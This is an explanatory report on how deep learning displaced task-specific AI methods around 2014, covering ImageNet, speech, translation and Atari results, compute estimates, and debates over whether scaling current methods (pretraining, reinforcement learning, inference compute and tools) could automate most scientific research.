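# Deep learning since 2014, and whether scaling current methods could automate scientific research

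## The question and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that uses examples to train neural networks, which are large mathematical functions full of adjustable numbers. For most of AI's history, researchers built a separate technique for each job, so a program for reading handwriting had little in common with one for playing chess. Around 2012, deep learning began to replace those techniques, starting with speech and image recognition, and it is now the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, of image generators and of most machine translation. Its models tend to improve as developers use more computation to train them, and a large model can do many different jobs. Some researchers therefore think that AI systems could come to do most scientific work if developers keep scaling them up. Others think that current methods lack something essential,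 or that the money, data or electricity will run out first.

### One task, three methods

Recognising a cat in a photograph is a convenient example of what changed. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. The Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) use a picture of 800 by 600 pixels, with three numbers between 0 and 255 for the colour of each pixel. A program has to get from these 1.44 million numbers to the word "cat", although no single number shows whether the picture contains one.

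A programmer can write exact instructions for sorting a list of numbers, but Li and colleagues write that there is "no obvious way to hard-code the algorithm" for recognising a cat. A hand-written program might find the edges in the picture and then look for two triangles on top of a circle. But every number in the grid changes when the camera moves, and cats curl up, sit in the shade and hide behind sofas. Each of these cases needs another rule, and the rules soon conflict.

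In another approach, people choose the features, which are measurable properties of the input, and a program learns from labelled photographs how to use them to make the final decision. Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues built a system of this type in *Cats and Dogs* (2012). For the animal's shape, they used one template of a cat's face and another of a dog's, each with a main part joined by imaginary springs to eight smaller ones. The program slid each template over the picture to find the best compromise between matching the edges and not stretching the springs. For the fur, it described a small patch every six pixels, matched each patch to the nearest of 4,000 typical textures, and counted how often each texture occurred. A standard learning method then learned how to weigh the face scores and the texture counts. The combined system told cats from dogs correctly in about 95% of test photographs.

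That system learned a fair amount from training, including which 4,000 textures to use. But the researchers had decided that faces and fur mattered and how to measure them. A springy model of a cat's face doesn't help to tell a lorry from a bus.

A deep network receives the raw pixel values and the correct label for each photograph, but no description of ears or fur. Its first layer computes simple combinations of neighbouring pixels, the next computes combinations of those, and so on up to a final layer that gives the answer. Training adjusts all the layers together until the answers are right. The features are the quantities that the middle layers compute. In image networks, the early layers usually end up responding to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures and to parts such as eyes. An engineer can use the same procedure to make a lorry recogniser by changing the photographs.

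### How a network learns

Li and colleagues give the example of a picture with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. A program scores each possible label by multiplying each pixel by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. With the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant 1.1, the score for "cat" is −96.8. Another set of weights gives "dog" a score of 437.9. If the picture shows a cat, these weights are bad because they score "dog" higher. The weights and constants are the program's parameters, the numbers that training sets. With a third label, "ship", the program has 15 of them. A neural network stacks many of these weighted sums in layers, with a non-linear step between layers, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Without that step, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

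To improve the parameters, the training procedure needs a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, called the loss. The usual method turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the picture shows a cat and the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, but if it gave "cat" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss is therefore large when the network is confident in a wrong answer. The loss over a set of examples is the average of their individual losses.

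Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For every parameter *w* it calculates the gradient, ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss *L* would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves each parameter a small step the other way:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size) × ∂L/∂w

It then repeats this with the next batch of examples, often hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the step size, but training sets the final values of the parameters. In a large network, engineers mostly cannot tell what an individual parameter does.

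### From text prediction to agents

Somebody has to label each cat photograph, which limits how many labelled ones there are. Text needs no labels when the task is to predict what comes next, because the passage itself contains the answer. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage in building a modern system, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. A network that can do the arithmetic in a worked physics problem will predict the next line of the solution better than one that cannot, so gradient descent favours parameters that get the arithmetic right.

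Most of these networks are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one token draw on the tokens before it, and training determines how much each one counts. In "the cat left the room because it was cold", the calculation at "it" can draw on both "cat" and "room". In the narrow sense, a large language model (LLM) is a transformer with billions of parameters, pretrained on text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for large transformers that handle images, computer code or commands to other software. The wider sense suits scientific work better because so much of it involves figures, data files and programs.

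Pretraining makes a model good at continuing text, including bad text. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it to produce text that succeeds at a task. The model makes several attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. The score can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation reaches the known answer. Unlike pretraining, which uses other people's writing, RL trains the model on its own attempts. The difficulty is finding a good score, because checking whether a research question was worth asking is much harder than checking a sum.

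Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. They describe an agent built on a language model as having two components, the model and a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools that the model's output calls for, records what has happened, and feeds the results back to the model. Suppose the task is to find out why a simulation gives the wrong temperature. The model writes a command to open the program, and the harness runs the command and returns the contents. The model then proposes a change, the harness reruns the simulation, and the loop continues without a person stepping in.

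### Counting compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used, in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for the compute *C* that it takes to train a transformer with *N* parameters on *D* tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from counting the operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out the gradient, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, because it has to calculate how the loss depends on both the parameters and the numbers that came in from the layer below. The total is 6N operations per token.

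Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost 19 years for this, and a thousand such machines about a week. The model in the example is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained at the AI company DeepMind and described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They also checked the rule against a fuller count for six smaller models, and the fuller count came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate. The gap was wider for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP and the fuller count gives 6.3 × 10²³. An error of about a quarter hardly matters when comparing models whose training compute differs tenfold or more.

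A parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much compute went into training a model, because models of the same size often differ in this respect. Llama 3 70B, a later model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, the same as Chinchilla, but *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule, that training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eleven times the figure for Chinchilla.

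Kaplan and colleagues' rule leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the amount of text the model has in view. This omission matters more for agents than it did for the models of 2020. The omitted part is tiny for short texts, but by their fuller formula, in a network of Chinchilla's width, it would equal all the computation the rule counts once the text in view reached about 98,000 tokens.

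Running a finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. Only the forward pass is necessary, so each token takes about 2N operations, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for the 70-billion-parameter model. An answer with 10,000 tokens of written-out reasoning takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and training the model took as much compute as 420 million such answers. To solve a hard problem, a developer can either train a larger model or use a hundred or a thousand times more inference compute on that problem alone, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many attempts and picking the best.

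### The argument

Scaling means increasing compute, data and model size while the method stays broadly the same. The argument that it could automate most of science has five premises:

1. One family of methods, deep learning, has replaced the task-specific ones.
2. Its performance improves regularly with scale.
3. The improvement carries over to many tasks.
4. Scale can grow far enough.
5. Nothing that research requires is out of its reach.

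Therefore scaling could plausibly yield systems that do most scientific work.

The premise about a single family of methods matters because research involves many kinds of work. If reading papers, planning experiments and analysing results each needed a different technique, automating science would take many separate inventions that no amount of compute could replace. With one method for all three tasks, increasing a single input, such as compute, might improve them all at once.

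The claim of regular improvement is about a measured quantity such as the loss, and a low loss is not useful in itself. A model could in principle become steadily better at predicting the text of chemistry papers without getting better at choosing which reaction to try. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that improvement carries over to many tasks.

Whether scale can grow far enough depends on how much scale would be sufficient and how much anyone can build. Chips, electricity, money and data limit how much anyone can build. The sufficient scale is harder to estimate, because it depends on how quickly performance improves with scale. Someone could accept that performance rises with every increase in compute and still reject the argument because they think the rise is too slow to reach a useful level before the resources run out.

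The last premise differs from the others because it is a claim that no obstacle exists. Critics dispute it by naming something that research needs and these methods lack, such as the ability to keep learning from a few new observations. A rising curve does not refute their objection if it measures something else. The conclusion is about *most* scientific work, so an obstacle that affects only a small part of research would not refute it. How serious an obstacle is also depends on what counts as scientific work, and on whether "these methods" means larger pretraining runs alone or pretraining together with reinforcement learning, inference compute and tools.

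The conclusion is only that the outcome is plausible, which is weaker than saying it is likely. If each of the five premises had a probability of 80% and they were independent, the probability that all five are true would be only about a third. These numbers are illustrative, and the premises are not independent, since whatever makes performance rise regularly with scale may also make it carry over between tasks. One false premise would not make the conclusion false, either. If some sciences kept their own specialised methods, for example, deep learning could still take over most of the work in the others.

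The argument also doesn't imply a date for automated science. Even if scale can grow far enough, people may pay for that growth quickly or slowly, so someone who expects automated science in three years can accept the same five premises as someone who expects it in fifty.

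## What changed in AI around 2014

By the end of 2014, deep networks had beaten well-established systems in computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation, and had learned to play several video games from the images on the screen. These results are the earliest evidence for the argument's first premise, that one family of methods has replaced the task-specific ones.

### Separate pipelines

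A team from the company NEC won the first ImageNet image-recognition contest, in 2010, with a program that worked in stages (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The program first described small patches of each photograph using two hand-designed features, SIFT, which recorded the directions of edges, and LBP, which recorded patterns of light and dark. Further stages turned these descriptions into one long list of numbers for each photograph. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for finding a boundary between classes, then learned which lists went with which labels.

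Speech recognisers used a different sequence of stages. One stage computed hand-designed features from short slices of sound. An acoustic model estimated which phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, the slices contained, and a hidden Markov model gave the probability of one sound following another. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) write in *Deep Speech* that specialists had to put a great deal of effort into tuning these stages, and had to re-engineer much of the system to cope with a noisy room.

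Phrase-based translation shared almost nothing with either, so a better way to describe edges in images didn't help it. A phrase-based system counted how often a short English phrase corresponded to a short French one in millions of translated sentences. To translate a new sentence, it searched for the combination of phrases that was most probable and read most like French.

### The results that displaced them

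The ImageNet contest gave each team about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Its usual measure is top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which none of a program's five guesses is the right label. The winners from 2010 to 2015 were:

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed features and an SVM | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed features and SVMs | 25.8% |
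| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | deep network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | several deep networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | deep network | 3.6% |

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type of deep network that applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. It had 60 million parameters and worked from the raw colour values. The error of 15.3% often quoted for AlexNet comes from a version with extra training data. The runner-up in 2012 still used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%. By 2013 most teams had switched to convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all had. VGG, the University of Oxford network that came second in 2014, reached 7.3%, so the low error did not depend on one company's design. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance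 range* gives an error of 5.1% for the better of the people who tried the task.

Detection is harder than naming what a photograph shows, because the program must also draw a box around each object. At the workshop for the 2012 contest, researchers argued about whether AlexNet's success would extend to detection, where progress had been slow since 2010. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) addressed this question in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, which introduced a system called R-CNN. An existing program proposed about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object. R-CNN stretched each region to a fixed size and passed it through a network of AlexNet's design, which produced 4,096 numbers. SVMs then used those numbers to classify the region.

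An older system used the same proposed regions with hand-designed features, so the comparison is unusually clean. On the PASCAL VOC 2010 test, it had a mean average precision of 35.1%, a score that drops with both missed objects and false alarms. R-CNN scored 50.2%, or 53.7% with an extra step that corrected the boxes. R-CNN scored higher in all 20 categories, and for cats the score rose from 46.1% to 65.9%. Part of the gain came from extra data, because Girshick and colleagues had first trained the network on ImageNet photographs.

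The margin was smaller in translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) joined two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a type with a built-in memory. The first takes in an English sentence word by word and produces a list of 8,000 numbers. The second starts from that list and produces French words one at a time until it reaches an end marker. The system learned from 12 million pairs of sentences, without being given a phrase table or any grammar. Training took about ten days on eight graphics processors.

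The measure was BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Five of these translators together scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. But the best system of that year scored 37.0, and a single new translator scored only 30.6. Feeding in the English sentence backwards had raised that score from 25.9, and Sutskever and colleagues said they could not fully explain why.

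Sutskever, who had also co-created AlexNet, and his colleagues argued that if a large network has parameters that solve a task, training with enough labelled examples will find them. They thought such parameters were likely to exist for anything people can do very quickly. No theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find them. But if the argument was right, a new task required more data and a bigger network, and no longer a new theory of the task.

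Hannun and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, applied much the same idea to speech. Their network, Deep Speech, took in a spectrogram, which shows how strong each pitch is at each moment, and gave probabilities for letters. They wrote that they did not need "even the concept of a 'phoneme.'" On a standard test of telephone conversations, it got 16.0% of words wrong, against 18.4% for the best earlier system. That earlier system already used a deep network as its acoustic model, so the newer step was removing the stages around it. Deep Speech still used a separate language model to correct misspellings, such as "bostin" for "boston".

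Which approach performed better depended on the amount of training data. With 300 hours of speech, Deep Speech had an error rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.5% for a conventional system trained on the same recordings. With 2,300 hours, its error rate fell to 16.0%, while a conventional system trained on 2,000 hours had 19.9%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the better Deep Speech result averaged four networks and the worse one used a single network. Still, more data helped Deep Speech far more than it helped the conventional systems. A year later, the same group reported in *Deep Speech 2* (2015) that its approach worked for both English and Mandarin with essentially no expert knowledge of either language.

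*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, 2013) used one network design, DQN, for seven Atari games. The network received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated how many points would follow each joystick move. Training moved each estimate towards the points scored next plus the network's own estimate of the points after that. Learning from consecutive screens in order is unstable because they are nearly identical, so the program stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them.

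DQN's average score beat those of earlier learning programs in every game, even though those programs used features that people had designed for Atari screens. In Breakout it averaged 168 points, against 31 for an expert human player. In Seaquest, where a player has to plan further ahead, it averaged 1,705 against the expert's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues changed only one setting between games, the number of frames the program skipped, because the usual number hid the blinking lasers in Space Invaders. But although they used the same method throughout, they trained a new network for each game. Success in 57 Atari games came in 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

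### Why it happened then

The core algorithms were old. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) point out that AlexNet had nearly the same layout as LeNet, a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. Backpropagation, the method for calculating the gradient in a network with many layers, became widely known in 1986. LSTM dates from 1997, and the learning rule in DQN from around 1990.

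Neural networks were popular in the 1990s but then lost ground to support vector machines (SVMs). Training a neural network was slow on ordinary processors, which do one calculation after another, and often ended in a poor solution, so researchers had to adjust the settings and start again. SVMs had mathematical guarantees and were about as accurate on the small datasets of the time.

Graphics processors removed the first obstacle. Manufacturers designed them for video games, where a chip must do the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once, and the weighted sums in a neural network require the same kind of arithmetic. In the late 2000s, Andrew Ng and his students showed that these chips could greatly speed up training. Engineers then began to choose networks that suited the chips. Hannun and colleagues, for instance, left LSTM out of Deep Speech because its extra steps would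 have slowed the calculation.

The internet and cheap labour made larger labelled datasets possible. The PASCAL VOC dataset of 2010 had 19,737 images in 20 categories, while ImageNet's contest that year had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. That was too many for a small team to label, so the organisers paid crowds of online workers. A large network needs this much data because it can memorise the examples if there are too few.

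Two small changes to training also helped. Older networks passed each weighted sum through an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. On the flat parts the gradient is close to zero, so training hardly changes the parameters. AlexNet replaced negative sums with zero and left positive sums unchanged, so the gradient does not shrink when a positive sum is large. It also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.

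Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning won because it could exploit graphics processors and large datasets to a greater extent than other methods, not because of an intellectual advance. The speech results support their point about data, but their dismissal of intellectual advances goes too far, because the design of the systems mattered too. In ImageNet's detection contest, the winning score rose from 22.6% to 43.9% between 2013 and 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues tested the effect of additional training data and found that each addition raised a given system's score by only about one to four points. Most of the rise came from better methods, including the switch to convolutional networks.

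### Choosing a year

Most histories start with AlexNet. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of scientists who were active in machine learning before AlexNet, counts 2013 as the first year of the new era because the AlexNet team presented its work in December 2012. Koch and Peterson's publication counts also show neural network research taking off in 2013. Yet *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) puts the boom "around the year of 2014" in its summary of Koch and Peterson's history.

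Several years could count as the turning point. In 2012 deep learning decisively won a contest in a single field, image recognition. By the end of 2014 it had strong results in object detection, translation, speech and games, and large companies were paying for it. Google bought DeepMind that year. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which later let models for text, images and sound share a network design as well as a training method. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model which showed that a single trained model could attempt many tasks.

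Deep learning's spread across fields is stronger evidence that one family of methods replaced the others than its first success, in image recognition. If it had worked only there, it would have been one more specialised technique. Because that spread was under way around 2014, the year is a defensible date for the change, and the rest of this report uses it.

The 2014 starting date is still a convention. Speech researchers were using deep networks as acoustic models before 2012. The winner of ImageNet's 2013 detection contest relied mainly on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. R-CNN still used SVMs, Deep Speech still used a language model, and the best translation system of 2014 still beat the neural one. Deep learning had only partly replaced older methods in these fields by 2014, and the change came later in the other sciences. *From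 inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 publications using deep learning have grown faster than research output as a whole in all four broad domains it covers, while older statistical methods such as linear regression have stagnated or lost ground.

### Did AlexNet break the trend?

AlexNet did not rise as far above the earlier trend in image recognition as one might expect of a turning point. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the history and future of AI progress, checked whether AlexNet's jump was worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate and found that it was not.

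The calculation is easy to reproduce. Between 2010 and 2011 the best error fell by 2.4 percentage points, from 28.2% to 25.8%. AlexNet then cut it by 9.4 points in a single year:

9.4 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years of progress

One year of progress was expected anyway, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. But the raw error rate may be the wrong scale, because going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. The lead is four years on a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the error counts equally, and six years using the reciprocal of the error (1 divided by the error).

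Two yearly results are weak evidence of a trend, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The 2012 runner-up's result suggests that the estimate is too low. Its error of 26.2% was slightly worse than the previous year's winner, although the organisers had changed some of the categories in between. If hand-designed features had already stopped improving, AlexNet's lead could represent almost any number of years of progress.

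The years after 2012 are better evidence than the jump itself. The winning error fell by about 9% of its value from 2010 to 2011, then by between 29% and 47% in each of the next four years. The faster pace lasted through the end of the table, whereas a lucky entry would have produced one jump and then a return to the old pace.

The objection refutes the popular story that AlexNet advanced the field by a decade overnight. But it doesn't affect the first premise, which is about which methods people use, because a new method can take over a field without a sudden jump in performance.

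### Did the tests favour deep learning?

Koch and Peterson raise the deeper doubt that deep learning may have won because of how the field measured progress. They trace this way of measuring it to 1985, when Allen Sears, a manager at the American military research agency DARPA, wanted proof that speech recognition was worth funding. He proposed a contest in which every team would run its program on the same unseen recordings and the most accurate would win. In the first contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, and the next year it won easily. The statistical pipeline that Deep Speech later displaced had thus risen through the same sort of contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that DARPA had the money and authority to make such tests the norm in AI.

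A benchmark of this kind usually measures only accuracy. In the 1990s researchers also valued methods that people could understand, or that learned from little data and came with mathematical guarantees. Deep learning is weak on all of these. Koch and Peterson argue that once a career depended on top scores, the safest choice was to make small improvements to the leading method. They argue that large companies had the same incentive, because adding data and computation was the most predictable way to improve. They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. Their counts show that publications on rival methods stayed roughly level after 2013 while publications on deep learning rose sharply, so the rival methods' share of the field shrank.

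If this is right, deep learning replaced the other methods partly because researchers stopped working on them. The first premise is still true, but it shows less than it seems to, because nobody knows how well those methods would have worked with a comparable effort.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, gives the opposite account in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews. He recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says it took a striking result on a widely understood benchmark to change minds. On his account, the bias before 2012 was against neural networks, and the benchmark corrected it. The contests fit his account. PASCAL VOC dates from 2005 and the telephone test for Deep Speech from 2000, so nobody had designed either with deep networks in mind, and researchers had spent years tuning the older methods on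 such tests.

*Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge research by its ideas instead of its scores, adds that the winning model often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. That concern is fair for a gap like the 1.5 BLEU points between the neural translator and the phrase-based system, but it applies much less to AlexNet's lead of almost ten points or R-CNN's lead in all 20 categories.

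Wilson's reply shows that deep learning succeeded because it was more accurate, but not that accuracy was the right thing to measure or that the neglected methods had no future. Both questions matter for automating science because the benchmarks left out qualities that scientists often need, including the ability to explain as well as predict and to learn from only a few observations.

### What forecasters expected

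Experts had misjudged neural networks before. In the early 1990s a program called TD-Gammon combined a small neural network with reinforcement learning and played backgammon at a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go went badly, and Mnih and colleagues describe a "widespread belief" afterwards that the approach worked only in backgammon, perhaps because the dice made the program try many positions. Most researchers in the area moved to simpler methods with better guarantees. Twenty years later, DeepMind took TD-Gammon's design as the starting point for DQN.

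Some enthusiasts, by contrast, predicted rapid progress. In 2015, *Deep Speech 2* concluded that a single speech system better than humans "in most scenarios" was "imminently achievable". That forecast is too vague to determine whether it has come true, or exactly when.

The best-known misjudgement concerned Go. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Ten years may have been a sensible estimate for the programs Coulom knew, which searched through possible moves. AlphaGo kept this search but used deep networks to choose promising moves and judge positions, which had been the hardest part to program by hand.

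## What counts as current methods

One could call AlphaGo an improved version of older Go programs or a new approach. Claims about whether scaling "current methods" could automate science are ambiguous in the same way, because they depend on how much the methods can change and still count as current.

People who disagree about scaling often mean different things by it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, quotes two well-known sceptics. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects to the kind of model: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Ilya Sutskever, co-creator of AlexNet, called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field had now returned to research, "just with big computers". He is saying that more compute needs to be combined with new ideas, and someone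 who expects a great deal from larger computers could agree.

### Two readings

Read narrowly, "current methods" means scaling up pretraining. A developer trains a larger model on more data, with the same objective of predicting the next token.

In the broad sense, "current methods" means the current recipe, which combines pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL), inference compute and tools. A developer can increase any of these separately. For example, a company that keeps the same pretrained model but runs ten times as much RL is scaling the current recipe but not pretraining.

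Some people use "current methods" even more loosely, to mean any deep learning. That includes untried designs, and the trends measured for today's language models are poor evidence about those. Others would include whatever AI research finds next. The claim then can't fail, because any method that succeeds would count as current in retrospect.

Under a reasonable rule, a change stays within the current recipe if it gives the same results for less compute or simply makes one of the parts bigger. It falls outside if it changes what the model learns to predict or when the model learns, such as by having it learn while people are using it. This rule is a convention, and some cases are hard to classify.

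### Prosaic AGI, the Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Three texts supply much of the vocabulary for this debate, and people often cite them for claims they don't contain.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote about "prosaic AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence (AGI) built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. AGI usually means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) describes prosaic AI as AI that "looks like current AI systems".

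Christiano's definition leaves room for a lot of change. He expected developers to learn many details on the way to prosaic AGI, such as the model's architecture and how to optimise it. The transformer, which appeared a year later, would probably have counted as one of these details. He also thought that somebody in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way to build AGI, could have given the same group of approaches a probability of 10–20%. This makes the category much broader than pretraining scaling.

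He put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, but he didn't predict that they would. He expected most of the training to use RL, and he didn't claim that compute alone would be enough. His purpose was to choose a research problem. If AGI might arrive without new ideas about intelligence, safety researchers had no reason to wait for such ideas before starting work.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use ever more computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge of the task. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Building in expert knowledge improves a program in the short term, but progress then levels off, and a general method overtakes it by using more computation. For example, the program that beat the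 world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess.

The chess program hardly learned at all, so Sutton's lesson covers search as well as learning and does not single out deep learning. He also cites speech recognition, where hidden Markov models beat hand-written rules and deep learning later displaced them. Another method could likewise displace the transformer without contradicting Sutton.

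In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Pretraining fits this goal poorly, since it trains a model to predict what people have already written. The essay does not mention language models, give a date for AGI, or claim that existing methods are enough.

The boldest of these claims is the "strong scaling hypothesis" of the independent writer Gwern Branwen. He set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Branwen contrasts this with a "weak" hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind, that AGI needs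 different algorithms, like the parts of a brain, and that researchers must invent the right ones one by one but can then scale each of them.

Branwen separates both hypotheses from what he calls the pretraining thesis, his explanation of why predicting text might lead to intelligence. He measures prediction error in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits, and knowing how often each letter and space occurs lowers it to about 5. A model's sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits, and people score about 0.7.

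The later gains are small but come from solving harder problems. A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, would save less than 0.02 bits per character. To get down to 0.7 bits per character, a model would also have to stop making mistakes about cause and effect or who is still alive in a story. The thesis is that a model can't predict text as well as a person without learning whatever a person needs to know to predict it.

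Branwen called this argument logically impeccable but, with good reason, had never found it convincing. It describes what a model with a low enough loss would be like, but doesn't show that training can reach that loss. Reaching it might take more text than exists, impossibly large models or a different architecture. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss kept falling roughly as earlier scaling laws had predicted, and because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input.

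He wrote that GPT was "Not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI, and he imagined a much larger pretrained transformer at the centre of an agent that learned thousands of tasks by RL. That is closer to the current recipe than to scaling pretraining alone. He answered "I don't know" to the question of what a model with up to a thousand times GPT-3's compute could do.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) criticize that answer in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, though they use "weak" and "strong" for a different pair of claims. Their weak claim is that error falls as a power law of compute, meaning by the same percentage each time compute doubles. Their strong claim is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that evidence could refute the weak claim but not the strong one, because supporters of the strong claim don't say which abilities will emerge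 or when. This is a fair criticism of Branwen's position in 2020. A forecaster can answer it by naming a task and an amount of compute in advance, and the claim about automating science needs the same precision.

### Hard cases

The following table applies the two readings to systems that people in this debate often disagree about.

| Case | Pretraining scaling? | Current recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model | Yes | Yes |
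| Reasoning model trained by RL | No | Yes |
| Many agents working in parallel | No | Yes |
| Language model with a proof checker | No | Yes |
| Weights that update during use | No | Depends on how they update |
| JEPA | No | No |
| New architecture discovered by an AI | Depends on what it changes | Depends on what it changes |

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, in some of its layers. For each token, a small learned router picks a few experts to use. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, the *N* in the compute formula is 50 billion, and training takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The model still learns by predicting text, so this is pretraining scaling with a design that needs less compute for a given number of parameters.

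Reasoning models show why the definition of "current methods" matters. Developers use RL to train them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Someone who said in 2020 that larger pretraining runs would never produce a good mathematician might feel vindicated, since these models also needed RL, but so might someone who had Branwen's agent in mind.

Running many agents in parallel is a way to use inference compute. The agents may split up a problem or check one another's work, and neither requires a new kind of learning. The case is less clear if people must design a different team for each science, because much of the skill would then be in the design.

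A proof checker is a program that verifies whether each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from rules that people wrote. The checker doesn't learn, but it counts as part of current methods because language models use it as a tool and its output can serve as the score in RL. Critics who think AI needs symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, could cite the combined system as evidence for their view. They would have a strong case if most of the progress came from people writing better rules. If it came mainly from larger models and more RL, with the checker unchanged, scaling would deserve most of the credit.

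Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training, as Transformer points out, so an agent has to use notes to recall what it learned the day before. Keeping notes is ordinary tool use, which counts as a current method. A company could also retrain its model every week on the results of its recent work, using current methods on a faster schedule. But a model that changed its own weights after a few observations, without losing old skills, would probably need a new way of learning and so would not count.

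LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) falls outside current methods for another reason. A language model predicts the next token, while a JEPA system predicts a compressed description of its input, such as video, which lets it ignore unimportant detail. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. JEPA uses deep networks and could benefit from scale. If it automated science, deep learning would have succeeded, and LeCun would still have been right about LLMs.

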